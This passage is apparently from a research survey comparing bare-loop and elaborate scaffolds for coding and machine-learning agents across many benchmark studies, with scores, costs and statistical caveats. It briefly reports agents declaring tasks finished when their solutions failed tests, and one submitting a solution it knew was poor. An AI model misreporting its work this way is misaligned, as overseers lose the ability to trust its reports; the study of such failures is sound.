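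Liu and Han's results for the same model also suggest that the bare loop isn't always better for it. OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on their 45 hard tasks, but mini-SWE-agent beat OpenCode by almost 9 on DeepSWE. Both experiments used nominally the same model and scaffolds, though the effort settings and scaffold versions may have differed. The gap between scaffolds most likely depends on the particular combination of model, scaffold and benchmark, so a gap measured for one combination is a poor guide to the gap for another.

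### Elaborate scaffolds compared with one another

If extra components raised scores, scaffolds with different components should score differently, and a scaffold should improve as its developers add to it. Two experiments test these predictions, though neither includes a bare loop.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three open-source agents with different designs. Goose loads a map of the project's files before it starts. OpenCode loads nothing in advance and keeps calling tools. OpenHands-SDK can delegate work to sub-agents and has explicit checking steps. They gave all three agents nearly the same instructions and ran each with two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, once on each of 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger relative of Terminal-Bench.

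Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in each of the others. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. Each of the 50 tasks is worth 2 points, and the interval for the largest gap runs from 0 to 18 points. The experiment could easily have missed an advantage of 5 or even 10 points.

The scaffolds did differ in how they failed. When Goose got stuck, it usually stopped without claiming success. OpenHands-SDK more often ran out of turns or declared a task finished when its solution failed the tests. OpenCode never falsely claimed success by Vats and Golev's classification, but it ran out of time more often than Goose did. These patterns were similar for both models, so they probably come from the scaffolds. They matter to someone who has to check an agent's work, even if the scaffolds solve the same share of tasks.

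Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested successive versions of one scaffold, Alibaba's command-line agent Qwen Code, whose developers released ten versions a week. They ran 35 successive releases with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They ran every task twice on each release, for 3,500 runs in total, and hosted the model themselves so that nobody could update it during the experiment.

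There was no statistically significant improvement in the share of tasks resolved across releases, and some early releases did better than later ones. Releases with more new features tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.438, but any gains from those releases didn't accumulate into a visible upward trend.

This experiment's fifty tasks and two runs are too few to detect a slow improvement of a few points. The 10-minute limit on each task may have hurt the later releases, since they made more tool calls. Some of the additions, such as security features, weren't meant to raise scores.

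Liu and Han ran a similar test on a stronger model, Claude Opus 5. On the 45 hard tasks, its result in a release of Claude Code from a year earlier was within one task of its result in the current release. Removing either the file-editing tools or the shell also changed the result by at most one task. Opus 5 could evidently do the work with whichever tools remained.

### Models that struggle with only a shell

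Comparing whole products doesn't show which component causes a gap. For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built their own scaffold so they could change one part at a time. In one test, they removed the read, write, search and web-fetch tools and left the model with a shell. They kept the planning tool and the management of long histories, so this was still more than a bare loop.

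The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved with the full set of tools and with the shell only. Nemotron-3 is a family of models from Nvidia, and the numbers after the names give their sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, full tools | Shell only | Terminal-Bench 2.1, full tools | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
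| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 128B | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The two large drops on SWE-bench Verified happened because the models used the shell-only interface poorly. The smallest Nemotron model kept calling tools that no longer existed, and 66% of its shell-only runs on Terminal-Bench ended that way. Mistral Medium 3.5 ended 32.8% of its shell-only runs on SWE-bench without editing any files, compared with 1.2% when it had the full tools. It solved more than two-thirds of these tasks when it had an editor, so it clearly had the skills they required.

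On Terminal-Bench, Mistral Medium 3.5 did better with only the shell than with every tool available, although the difference could be chance. Even with all of them, it did 72% of its work there through the shell, compared with 40% on SWE-bench.

A test in a bare loop can therefore badly underestimate some models. The only way to tell whether it does for a given model is to run that model in an elaborate scaffold too. None of the seven models that Liu and Han tested, nor the three in SWE-Bench Pro V2, showed anything close to Mistral's 23-point drop in mini-SWE-agent.

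### What the extra machinery costs

Scaffolds differ much more in token use than in score. In Vats and Golev's experiment with Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task, OpenHands-SDK about 841,000 and OpenCode about 1.15 million. With MiniMax M2.5, OpenCode again used roughly 40 times as many tokens as Goose. They conclude that the choice of scaffold hardly affects the success rate but can greatly affect the cost.

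The factor of 40 is probably too high. Goose took about 18 turns per task, so its total is only about 750 tokens per turn. A scaffold normally resends the instructions and the whole history every turn, which alone should take far more. Goose reports just one total, while the figures for the other two include text that the provider had stored from the previous turn. Vats and Golev say differences in token accounting probably contribute to the gap, though they consider the ratio robust.

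Liu and Han's cost figures are more reliable because they price fresh input, cached input and output separately at the vendor's list rates. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set of tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost only 3% more than the cheapest. Claude Opus 5.5 cost 42 cents per hard task in Claude Code and 39 cents in each of the other scaffolds. GLM-5.3-Flash, however, cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode. It succeeded on 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, a difference that could easily be chance.

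The bare loop, mini-SWE-agent, sometimes used the most tokens or cost the most money. It sends only about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at each step, while Claude Code sends 16,600. But its history keeps growing, so later steps in a long run use more tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash typically took 141 steps in the bare loop and 104 in Claude Code, and the bare loop used the most tokens of the three scaffolds. With HY4-Preview, another of the seven models, the bare loop also cost the most, at 3.20 to 4.13 yuan per task compared with 1.63 to 2.41 in OpenCode.

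The other experiments were just as mixed. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every scaffold. When Fan and colleagues gave the largest Nemotron model only a shell, it cost 53% less on SWE-bench and scored higher. Mistral Medium 3.5, however, cost 24% more per task on Terminal-Bench with only a shell.

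Adding features to a single scaffold tended to make it use more resources. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that later releases of Qwen Code used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls as early ones, with no measurable improvement in the share of bugs fixed. The model and the tasks stayed the same, so the increase came from the scaffold.

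## Does the result hold for long tasks and machine-learning research?

A scaffold has more to do on a long task than on a bug fix. The history can outgrow the context window, an early mistake can affect hours of later work, and the agent has to choose which of several approaches to spend its remaining time on. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), a position paper, calls the scaffold "the binding constraint" on how well agents perform over long tasks. Its argument, drawn from control engineering, is that the scaffold is the controller that feeds results back to the model, so reliability over a long run depends on it.

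That shows an agent needs a loop, but a bare loop already feeds results back. Only experiments can show whether a more elaborate controller does better. So far, strong models have mostly done as well without an elaborate controller on jobs of up to a day, although few of the experiments used a loop as bare as mini-SWE-agent's.

### Claude Code and Codex on METR's tasks

METR measures most time horizons in Triframe or a plain ReAct loop. People sometimes doubt the results because they expect Claude Code and Codex to do much better, given how much work has gone into them. To check this, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and in February 2026 it published a comparison with its earlier measurements of Opus 4.5 in the ReAct loop and GPT-5 in Triframe.

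METR made small changes to both products, such as adding messages that told the agent how much of its token budget remained. It then read the transcripts of tasks on which the products did far worse than its own scaffolds, looking for technical faults. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. Because METR checked only the products' bad results, the corrections could only have helped the products.

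To compare the time horizons, METR repeatedly resampled its data at random and recalculated both figures. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat the ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly a tie. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was probably the better scaffold, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Only the Opus 4.5 comparison tests an elaborate scaffold against a bare loop. Codex is a simple loop with a better file editor and a much longer prompt, while Triframe consults advisers and raters before every action. If the GPT-5 result is real, it favours Triframe, the more elaborate scaffold. In METR's preliminary measurements, GPT-5 also seemed to do better in Triframe than in ReAct, but Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct.

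An elaborate scaffold might also need more tokens. Each model had the same budget in both of its scaffolds, 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. METR plotted the score each agent would have had at every smaller budget, counting unfinished runs as failures. If an agent has enough tokens, its score should level off before it reaches the limit, but the score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code didn't clearly do so. METR reran that agent with 32 million tokens, and its preliminary time horizon barely changed.

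The transcripts showed some odd behaviour:

- GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a short report to a user who didn't exist, offering, for example, to commit its changes.
- Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests that the model dislikes un-checking items on a list.
- In a task that limited how often the agent could query a function, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code spent most of its allowance through an automated script that didn't print the results. It did this in several runs.

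The first two probably come partly from the scaffolds. Both products prompt the model to keep to-do lists, and people mostly use them interactively, checking in on the work. METR's tasks have no user to do this.

METR also lists reasons why the products might do better than it found. Its versions of them were still rough, and a prompt that discouraged giving up early might have helped moderately. OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex model might suit Codex better than GPT-5 does, though METR doubts that it would more than double the time horizon. That leaves room for smaller gains. This test would probably not detect a scaffold that lengthened the horizon by a third, because METR's suite has few very long tasks, and those matter most for a strong model's time horizon.

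Earlier trials of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, and of Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, hadn't shown major improvements either. METR concludes that the difference probably isn't huge for other recent models. All the models it tested date from 2025.

### Building up a machine-learning agent piece by piece

Some of the most elaborate scaffolds are built for machine-learning engineering, with search trees, populations of competing programs and teams of specialised agents. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, question two common reasons for these scaffolds. The first is that a model can't run the code it writes, but models trained to use tools now can. The second is that a day-long job needs special memory, but such a job may not produce enough text to need it, and some models can now read a million tokens at once.

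The experiments used 30 of MLE-bench's 75 Kaggle competitions. Each agent had one GPU and, in most experiments, 24 hours. Unless noted otherwise, the model was GLM 5.2. The main measures were how often an agent won a medal and its percentile, the share of human entries it beat. Agents often produce several submissions, so a third measure was the score an agent would have received if it had always picked its best one.

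They first compared a chat interface with a coding session. In the chat version, the scaffold described the data, the model wrote a complete program in one reply, and the scaffold ran it. If the program failed, the model saw the error and tried again. In the session, the same model could open the data files, run code and debug for itself. Each version had six hours. The session greatly improved the scores of GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, and even helped Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model. No later change had nearly as large an effect. The position paper is therefore right that closing the loop matters a great deal.

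They then ran a series of shorter sessions over 24 hours and varied how the scaffold chose each session's starting point. The table compares four such strategies with one long session on 29 competitions.

| Strategy | Each new session starts from | Percentile, agent's pick | Percentile, best submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | the latest solution | 64.7 | 66.9 |
| Greedy | the solution with the best validation score | 66.2 | 69.0 |
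| UCB1 | a solution chosen by a formula that balances high scores against neglected options | 66.9 | 70.9 |
| Best-of-N | nothing | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Malena | (one session throughout) | 69.3 | 71.2 |

The four search strategies were statistically indistinguishable. The largest difference was UCB1's lead of 2.7 points over Best-of-N, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 6.6.

Malena, the baseline agent, leaves the search to the model. It runs one session for the whole 24 hours, and if the model stops early, the scaffold sends it the time remaining and a prompt to continue. Malena won medals in 59.4% of the competitions, which was 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points more than each of the four strategies. All four differences were statistically significant, but when measured by percentile, Malena was clearly ahead only of Chain and Best-of-N.

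Malena's advantage over Best-of-N came almost entirely from choosing better among its submissions. The two methods' best submissions were equally good, but Best-of-N often failed to pick its best one. Brilliantov and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that this is because each independent session sets aside its own validation data, so scores aren't comparable across sessions. Agentless had the same trouble choosing among its patches.

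Malena is more than a bare loop. It runs on OpenCode, whose tools include a to-do list and sub-agents, and Brilliantov and colleagues added tools for registering submissions, running jobs in the background, and checking the hardware and the time left. The experiment shows that a general coding agent doesn't need extra machinery for machine-learning research, but it doesn't show that a hundred lines of code and a shell are enough.

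Some of the small tools mattered. Malena won medals in 62.1% of the competitions without the background jobs, and in 50.6% when the time and hardware tool was also removed. The agent seems to have lost track of time. But when the scaffold automatically reported the time at four fixed points in the run, the medal rate fell to 48.9%. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the unexpected messages distracted the model.

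### More agents

Brilliantov and colleagues next added multi-agent designs, which they tested on 14 harder competitions that Kimi K3 had solved and Gemma 4 31B had not. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| Version of Malena | Percentile | Medal rate | Medal rate, best submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.5 (62.5–70.0) | 55.7% (48.2–62.9) | 60.4% |
| Encouraged to delegate to sub-agents | 63.6 (59.3–68.3) | 45.2% (38.1–54.8) | 47.0% |
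| Three independent agents | 67.8 (64.6–70.6) | 52.4% (42.8–61.9) | 60.7% |
| Three agents that can message one another | 58.9 (53.5–64.1) | 33.3% (23.8–40.5) | 53.0% |

Of these changes, only messaging had a statistically significant effect, and it was harmful. Three agents that could message one another had a medal rate 22.4 percentage points lower than a single agent's. Part of the loss again came from choosing poorly among their submissions, since their best ones would have earned medals in 53.0% of the competitions.

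The three agents shared one machine and competed for the same GPU, so the result shows only that splitting a fixed budget among agents didn't help. Three agents with three GPUs might do better than one. Brilliantov and colleagues also tried only simple forms of coordination and leave more sophisticated ones to future work.

The tested components did help in some cases. When each session lasted only six hours, adding six interventions together, including sub-agents and a tool for finding pretrained models, raised the medal rate from 36.8% to 41.8%, a significant gain.

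### Against four published systems

Their own simplified versions of these components might be worse than the real ones, so Brilliantov and colleagues also ran four published systems with the same models, hardware and time:

- MLEvolve searches a tree of complete training programs, which it creates through many separate model calls.
- AiScientist works in one conversation, keeps its records in files, and can start sub-agents.
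- Arbor has a coordinator that maintains a tree of ideas and hands them to other agents to test.
- ScienceFlow runs one or more exploratory workers in parallel.

This table gives the share of the 30 competitions in which each system won a medal with the submission it picked. A dash means there is no result for that combination.

| Model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
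| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | – | 20.0% | 22.2% | – |

The paper's headline result is that Malena led the best of the others by 15 points with GLM 5.2, but that lead isn't typical. With Kimi K3, Malena tied with Arbor on medals, though it had a significant lead of 4.3 points in percentile. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor was slightly ahead, by a margin that could be chance.

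Gemma 4 31B, the weakest of the four models, was the exception. With Gemma, MLEvolve beat Malena by 10.5 percentile points, a significant difference, although the difference in medals was not significant. Weaker models may need more support from a scaffold. Gemma also has a smaller context window than the others, which could hurt it in a day-long session.

Brilliantov and colleagues built Malena, so they may have put more effort into it than into its rivals. They report the changes they made to the rival systems, and one case shows how much such work can matter. With DeepSeek V4 Flash at maximum reasoning effort, MLEvolve took so long on each call that it tried only 18.5 solutions per run. At medium effort it tried 62.8, and its medal rate on a ten-competition subset rose from 0% to 25%. They used medium effort in the comparison, but other rivals may still have had settings that nobody improved.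 Malena's lead was also largest with GLM 5.2, the model they used for most of the experiments on Malena's design, so some of that lead may come from tuning.

Kaggle competitions are public, so a model's training data may include winning solutions. Brilliantov and colleagues checked for this and also ran three of the systems on 40 NatureBench tasks, with eight hours per task. In each one, the agent tries to beat the published result of a recent paper from a Nature-family journal. With GLM 5.2, Malena succeeded on 21.7% of the tasks, AiScientist on 17.5% and MLEvolve on 10.8%. With Kimi K3, Malena and AiScientist were nearly level at 26.7% and 27.1%, and MLEvolve succeeded on 11.7%.

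MLEvolve may have been at a disadvantage on NatureBench, which lets agents request their score as often as they like and counts the best one. MLEvolve typically requested its score 8 times per run, compared with 16 for Malena and 18 for AiScientist.

With GLM 5.2, Malena's model calls cost about $12.12 per run, mostly for resending a day's worth of history. That is roughly six times AiScientist's $1.95, but renting the GPU for 24 hours costs another $24 to $85, so Malena's total bill would be only about 12% to 39% higher. The sixfold difference would matter much more on a long job that doesn't need a GPU. With Kimi K3, which has a high price for output text, MLEvolve cost the most.

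### How the agent searched without a search tree

Published systems impose a search because their designers doubt that a model can explore well by itself. Brilliantov and colleagues read the records of GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 to see what the models did without an imposed search.

In Malena, both models usually built one general pipeline for the whole competition and spent the rest of the run trying changes to its code. They kept the models they had trained, their data-loading code and their validation splits from one attempt to the next. A tree search that starts each attempt as a separate program loses much of this work.

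Brilliantov and colleagues also labelled the techniques in each run. Malena began with a balance of data preparation, feature design, model choice and training, then moved towards the end to methods for improving the score further, such as combining several models. MLEvolve's mix hardly changed after the first tenth of the run. Malena still went beyond standard recipes. It and MLEvolve used the rarest techniques of the systems compared.

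The agent also adapted to its deadline. In a separate test with a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, runs with different time limits had different scores after the same number of hours, although their prompts were otherwise almost identical. The model now seems to do planning that earlier systems wrote into the scaffold, at least for competitions with a score to improve.

The case for memory tools is stronger. Brilliantov and colleagues ran Malena with GLM 5.2 on ten competitions and summarised the history whenever it reached 64,000 tokens, instead of letting it grow to a million. This happened about ten times per run, and each summary discarded around three-quarters of the text. The medal rate fell from 57.5% to 50.0%. If the agent had always picked its best submission, the rate would have fallen from 65.0% to 50.0%. With 40 runs in each group, the intervals overlap. The result is consistent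 with a model doing worse when its history no longer fits in context, in which case better memory tools might be worth having.

### Office work and research chores

Most professional work doesn't give an agent a score to keep improving, as competitions do. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) designed Agents' Last Exam around long jobs from 55 fields, and many of these jobs take an agent hours. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* explains that programs grade the work against hidden reference answers. An agent gets a full pass only if it completes the whole task, and the average full-pass rate on the hardest tier is 2.6%.

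In *Does the Harness Matter?*, Huang and Sun (2026), two of the benchmark's developers, used it to test scaffolds. Scores varied by 18.0 points across models in the same scaffold, OpenClaw, but by only 5 to 6 points across scaffolds running the same model. Among five scaffolds running GPT-5.5, neither more tools nor more product features was associated with a higher score.

They also made ALE-Claw, a smaller version of OpenClaw that drops the personal-assistant features and keeps the core loop. It scored in the same range as OpenClaw with 44% fewer input tokens, 41% lower cost and 60% less time. Like Malena, it is more than a bare loop, since it has to operate graphical programs as well as a shell.

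The comparison of 18 points with 5 or 6 depends on the choice of models and scaffolds, and adding a weak model would widen the 18-point range. On the hardest tier, nearly every run fails, so all the scaffolds score about the same and the results can't show whether any of them helps.

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Act As a Real Researcher*, tested smaller research chores that are easy for people but hard for agents. In one, the agent reviews a paper with fabricated data, which a careful reader can spot because all the results end in the same digits. In another, a supervisor tells the agent to change a result to fit the hypothesis. Each agent attempted 82 tasks once. The table shows the share it passed with a strong model and with a weaker one.

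| Scaffold | MiniMax-M2.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 56.8% | 68.3% | 11.5 |
| Hermes | 58.1% | 64.6% | 6.5 |
| Claude Code | 56.1% | 62.2% | 6.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a rigid scaffold can hold a strong model back while a minimal one lets it improve. All three models that ran in both scaffolds did better with mini-SWE-agent than with Claude Code. But Opus 4.7 did better by only five of 82 tasks, and a score from a single attempt at each task can easily be off by that much. Claude Code was also the only scaffold in which Opus 4.7 noticed the fabricated data. Almost all the runs finished in under ten minutes, so the experiment measures research judgement and can't show whether the result holds for long tasks.

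A badly matched scaffold can still greatly reduce performance. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports results for three models on ClawMark, a benchmark of long workplace tasks. On one percentage measure, the scaffolds Codex, OpenCode and Pi averaged between 89% and 92% despite their quite different designs, while a fourth, DeepAgents, averaged 63%.

### Long games, where a better scaffold did help

The clearest evidence for elaborate scaffolds on long tasks comes from programs that improve a scaffold automatically by running it, examining its failures and rewriting it. But *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found that on Terminal-Bench this often helped less than using more computation on each task. The paper's explanation is that a shell and a basic prompt are already enough for most of the tasks a model can solve.

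The same approach clearly helped on two long games. The games were hard and unlike the models' training tasks, and they gave detailed feedback that the rewriting program could use. A model that has to learn an unfamiliar game may benefit from tools and instructions made for it, whereas a model trained on thousands of coding tasks can already work on code.

It isn't clear how well such gains transfer to other tasks and models. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote a scaffold for long machine-learning research tasks over four rounds. The new scaffold raised the average score by 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop it, by 0.06 on related tasks with the same model, and by 0.03 on related tasks with GPT-5.5. It gave no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task. The new scaffold seems to provide specialised know-how rather than a generally better way to run an agent, though that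 know-how is useful to someone who has many tasks of one kind.

### Long tasks that nobody has compared

None of these experiments ran an agent for more than a day. A week-long task would force any scaffold to discard or summarise most of its history, and Malena's results with a small context window suggest that this is where a bare loop would first do worse. The day-long runs tested Malena and its rivals but not mini-SWE-agent, which has no way to shorten its history.

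MLE-bench and NatureBench both give the agent a score to work towards. Much research has no such score, and an agent might spend hours on a bad question without noticing. Outside review of its plans could help, but no one has tested a reviewing agent against a bare loop on this kind of research.

Another gap in the evidence is jobs with costly or irreversible actions. METR's example of the wasted queries suggests that a scaffold that checks an action before taking it could help on such jobs, even if it adds nothing on tasks where the agent can retry without penalty. No one has compared scaffolds on long projects in which a person answers questions and corrects the agent along the way, although Claude Code and Codex were designed with that kind of user in mind.

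## Does the scaffold's advantage shrink as models get stronger?

On bug-fixing benchmarks, elaborate scaffolds probably help stronger models less than weaker ones, though the evidence is thinner than people who make this claim often suggest. On two benchmarks with less familiar kinds of work, only the strongest models consistently gained from an elaborate scaffold.

In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo scored 7 points higher with SWE-agent's interface than with a plain shell, while in 2026 four recent models scored an average of 0.2 points higher with Claude Code than with mini-SWE-agent. But the tasks and scaffolds changed between those experiments as well as the models, so the recent gap may be small for reasons unrelated to the models' strength.

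The claim is that a scaffold's advantage depends on the model's strength, which is called an interaction. Suppose a weak model solves 30% of a set of tasks in a bare loop and 42% in an elaborate scaffold, and a strong model solves 60% and 63%. The elaborate scaffold adds 12 points for the weak model and 3 for the strong one, so its advantage shrinks by 9 points. Measuring this requires running at least two models in the same two scaffolds on the same tasks.

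*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) finds that scores vary 5.2 times as much across eight models as across four scaffolds. But its statistical model gives each scaffold one fixed effect that applies to every model, so it can't show whether a scaffold's advantage shrinks as models get stronger.

### How many tasks it takes to see a gap shrink

When a model attempts the same tasks in two scaffolds, most tasks come out the same way in both, and only the others affect the gap. Let b be the number of tasks that the model solves only in the elaborate scaffold, c the number it solves only in the bare loop, and n the total. Then:

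```
gap            = (b − c) / n
95% half-width ≈ 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n
```

The half-width is how far the true gap could plausibly lie on either side of the measured one. When b and c are nearly equal, it is about 1.96 × √(b + c) / n. If 75 of 500 tasks come out differently, the half-width is 1.96 × 8.66 / 500, or 3.4 points. If 19 of 63 tasks do, it is 13.6 points.

If those 19 tasks split 11 to 8 in favour of the elaborate scaffold, the measured gap is 4.8 points, but the true gap could be anywhere from about −9 to +18. A tester could correctly report "no significant difference" even though the elaborate scaffold might be 15 points better. On a set this small, an exact test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the split is at least 15 to 4, a gap of 17.5 points. With 500 tasks and different results on 75 of them, a gap of 3.8 points (47 to 28) is enough.

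Showing that two scaffolds are equally good requires choosing a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and checking that the whole interval lies within it. An interval of ±3.4 points around zero passes, and one of ±13.6 points fails.

Detecting a shrinking gap is harder still, because it means subtracting one uncertain gap from another. With 500 tasks, and scaffold results that differ on 75 of them for each of two models, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 7 points in the gap. With 63 tasks and differing results on 19, the drop would have to be about 27 points for the same chance.

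Repeating each task helps, but it doesn't make up for having few tasks. Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1* describes 27,280 runs, four for each combination of 22 scaffold configurations, five models and 62 tasks. Runta, whose computing environments hosted the runs, picked the best-value scaffold for each model by cost and pass rate. It then redrew the 62 tasks at random 4,000 times and picked again each time. Codex stayed first with GLM-5.3 in 99.6% of the draws, but the winners for the other four models stayed first in 25% to 53%.

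### The same two scaffolds with several models

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, ran three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on all 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares the models' scores in Terminus-2, a scaffold with only a terminal, and in Codex, their native scaffold.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |
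| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 |

The gap between mini and the full model is too large to be due to chance, even if a third of the tasks came out differently in the two scaffolds. For GPT-5, an older model, CAIS reports a gap of about 25 points. This is the best evidence that the scaffold's advantage shrinks as models get stronger, but it covers only one developer's models and that developer's own scaffold.

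The three models scored within 4 points of one another in Codex, where they had familiar tools, and most of the difference between them appeared only in the plain terminal. The smaller models' weakness therefore seems to be more in using the interface than in fixing the bugs.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, tested more models, running five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 300 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks, with the models' separate reasoning mode turned off. Among the Qwen models, OpenCode's lead fell steadily from about 6 points (18 tasks) with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 points (8 tasks) with Qwen3.7-Max. If a fifth of the tasks came out differently in the two scaffolds, each gap would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so a drop of 3.3 points could easily be chance.

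Across the five DeepSeek models, OpenCode's advantage over the bare loop grew and then shrank as the models got stronger. OpenCode hardly helped DeepSeek-R1, the weakest, helped DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 more, and scored almost the same as the bare loop with DeepSeek-V4-Pro (34.3% to 33.7%). Hu and colleagues suggest that a model needs some skill to use a complex scaffold at all, and that a strong enough model can do without one.

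They also matched entries from the public SWE-bench Verified ranking. SWE-agent's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 9.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenHands' lead fell from 13.6 to 5.5. As in other leaderboard comparisons, the settings and exact model and scaffold versions may differ between entries.

### Thirteen models in their own scaffolds

Ramp, a finance software company, ran a set of models in their native scaffolds and in a generic scaffold with only a shell. In November 2026, *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) compared 13 models' losses in the generic scaffold with their scores on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's general measure of model ability. The table shows the three largest losses and the three best results.

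| Model | Index | Native | Generic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Models with higher index scores tended to lose less. The straight line micjm fitted has an R² of 0.304, so it accounts for about 30% of the variation in the losses. The p-value is 0.051, so if there were no relationship, a trend at least this strong would turn up about one time in twenty. By a rough calculation, the correlation of 0.55 has a 95% interval from 0 to 0.85, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent.

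GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have nearly the same index score, but Terra lost 9 points more. The native scaffolds may explain this, since each developer has its own. If Codex helps OpenAI's models (Luna and Terra) a lot and Claude Code adds little to Anthropic's (Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5), those four of the six rows would look as they do whatever the models' strength. CAIS's figures show that Codex can help OpenAI's smaller models that much.

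### Seven scaffolds with ten models

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested the related claim that weaker models are more sensitive to the choice of scaffold. Their tasks imitate everyday digital work, such as cleaning sales data or collecting documents from participants, and programs award partial credit for each finished part. They ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general tasks, once each.

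The spread among a model's seven average scores tended to be smaller for models with higher scores. The rank correlation was −0.76, where −1 would mean that the order of the spreads exactly reversed the order of the scores. Without Qwen3.8-27B, whose scores ranged from 25.9 to 65.1, the correlation was −0.67.

Most of this pattern comes from two scaffolds, Goose and Nanobot. Qwen3.8-27B scored 25.9 and 34.3 in them but between 58 and 65 in the other five, and Gemma 4 31B also did several points worse in them. Such low scores reduce a model's average and increase its spread, which produces a negative correlation. Without Goose and Nanobot, the correlation recalculated from the published scores is only about −0.15. In the five remaining scaffolds, Gemma had the lowest average of the ten models and also the smallest spread, at 0.8 points. So weaker models did badly in two particular scaffolds,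 which is a much narrower finding than weaker models being more sensitive to scaffolds in general.

The result also depends on how testers measure success. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score and one of the smaller spreads, but the share of tasks on which it earned full credit varied by 9.1 points across the scaffolds, compared with 13.5 points for GLM-5.3. With one attempt at each of 274 tasks, seven equally good scaffolds would still differ by roughly 5 to 7 points through chance, so the scaffolds probably account for part of GLM-5.3's 13.5-point spread. Someone who needs finished work may have more reason to choose a scaffold carefully than the average scores suggest.

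None of the seven scaffolds is a bare loop, so *Harness-Bench* can't show whether strong models can do without an elaborate one.

Other experiments also suggest that a scaffold's effect depends on the model, but they don't show that it depends on the model's strength. Across the seven models that Liu and Han tested on hard bugs, the gap between OpenCode and each of the other two scaffolds varied more than chance would predict (p = 0.013 and 0.019, before correction for multiple tests). One cause was how OpenCode handled replies that hit the length limit, which hurt Qwen3.8-27B but has little to do with a model's strength. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models applied banking conduct rules in five scaffolds, with 156 cases for each combination. Its test of whether the scaffold's effect depended on the model gave p = 0.07, which the paper calls "suggestive rather than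 conclusive".

### Very small models

Scaffolds can make a large difference to models small enough to run on a laptop. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) describe a scaffold for models of one to nine billion parameters. They compared it with Goose, OpenCode and a third open scaffold, using four models and 18 tasks, for 288 runs in total. The average score was 0.886 out of 1 with Mingbird and 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405 with the others. With the smallest model, a two-billion-parameter Gemma, Mingbird scored 0.821 and the next best scaffold scored 0.271.

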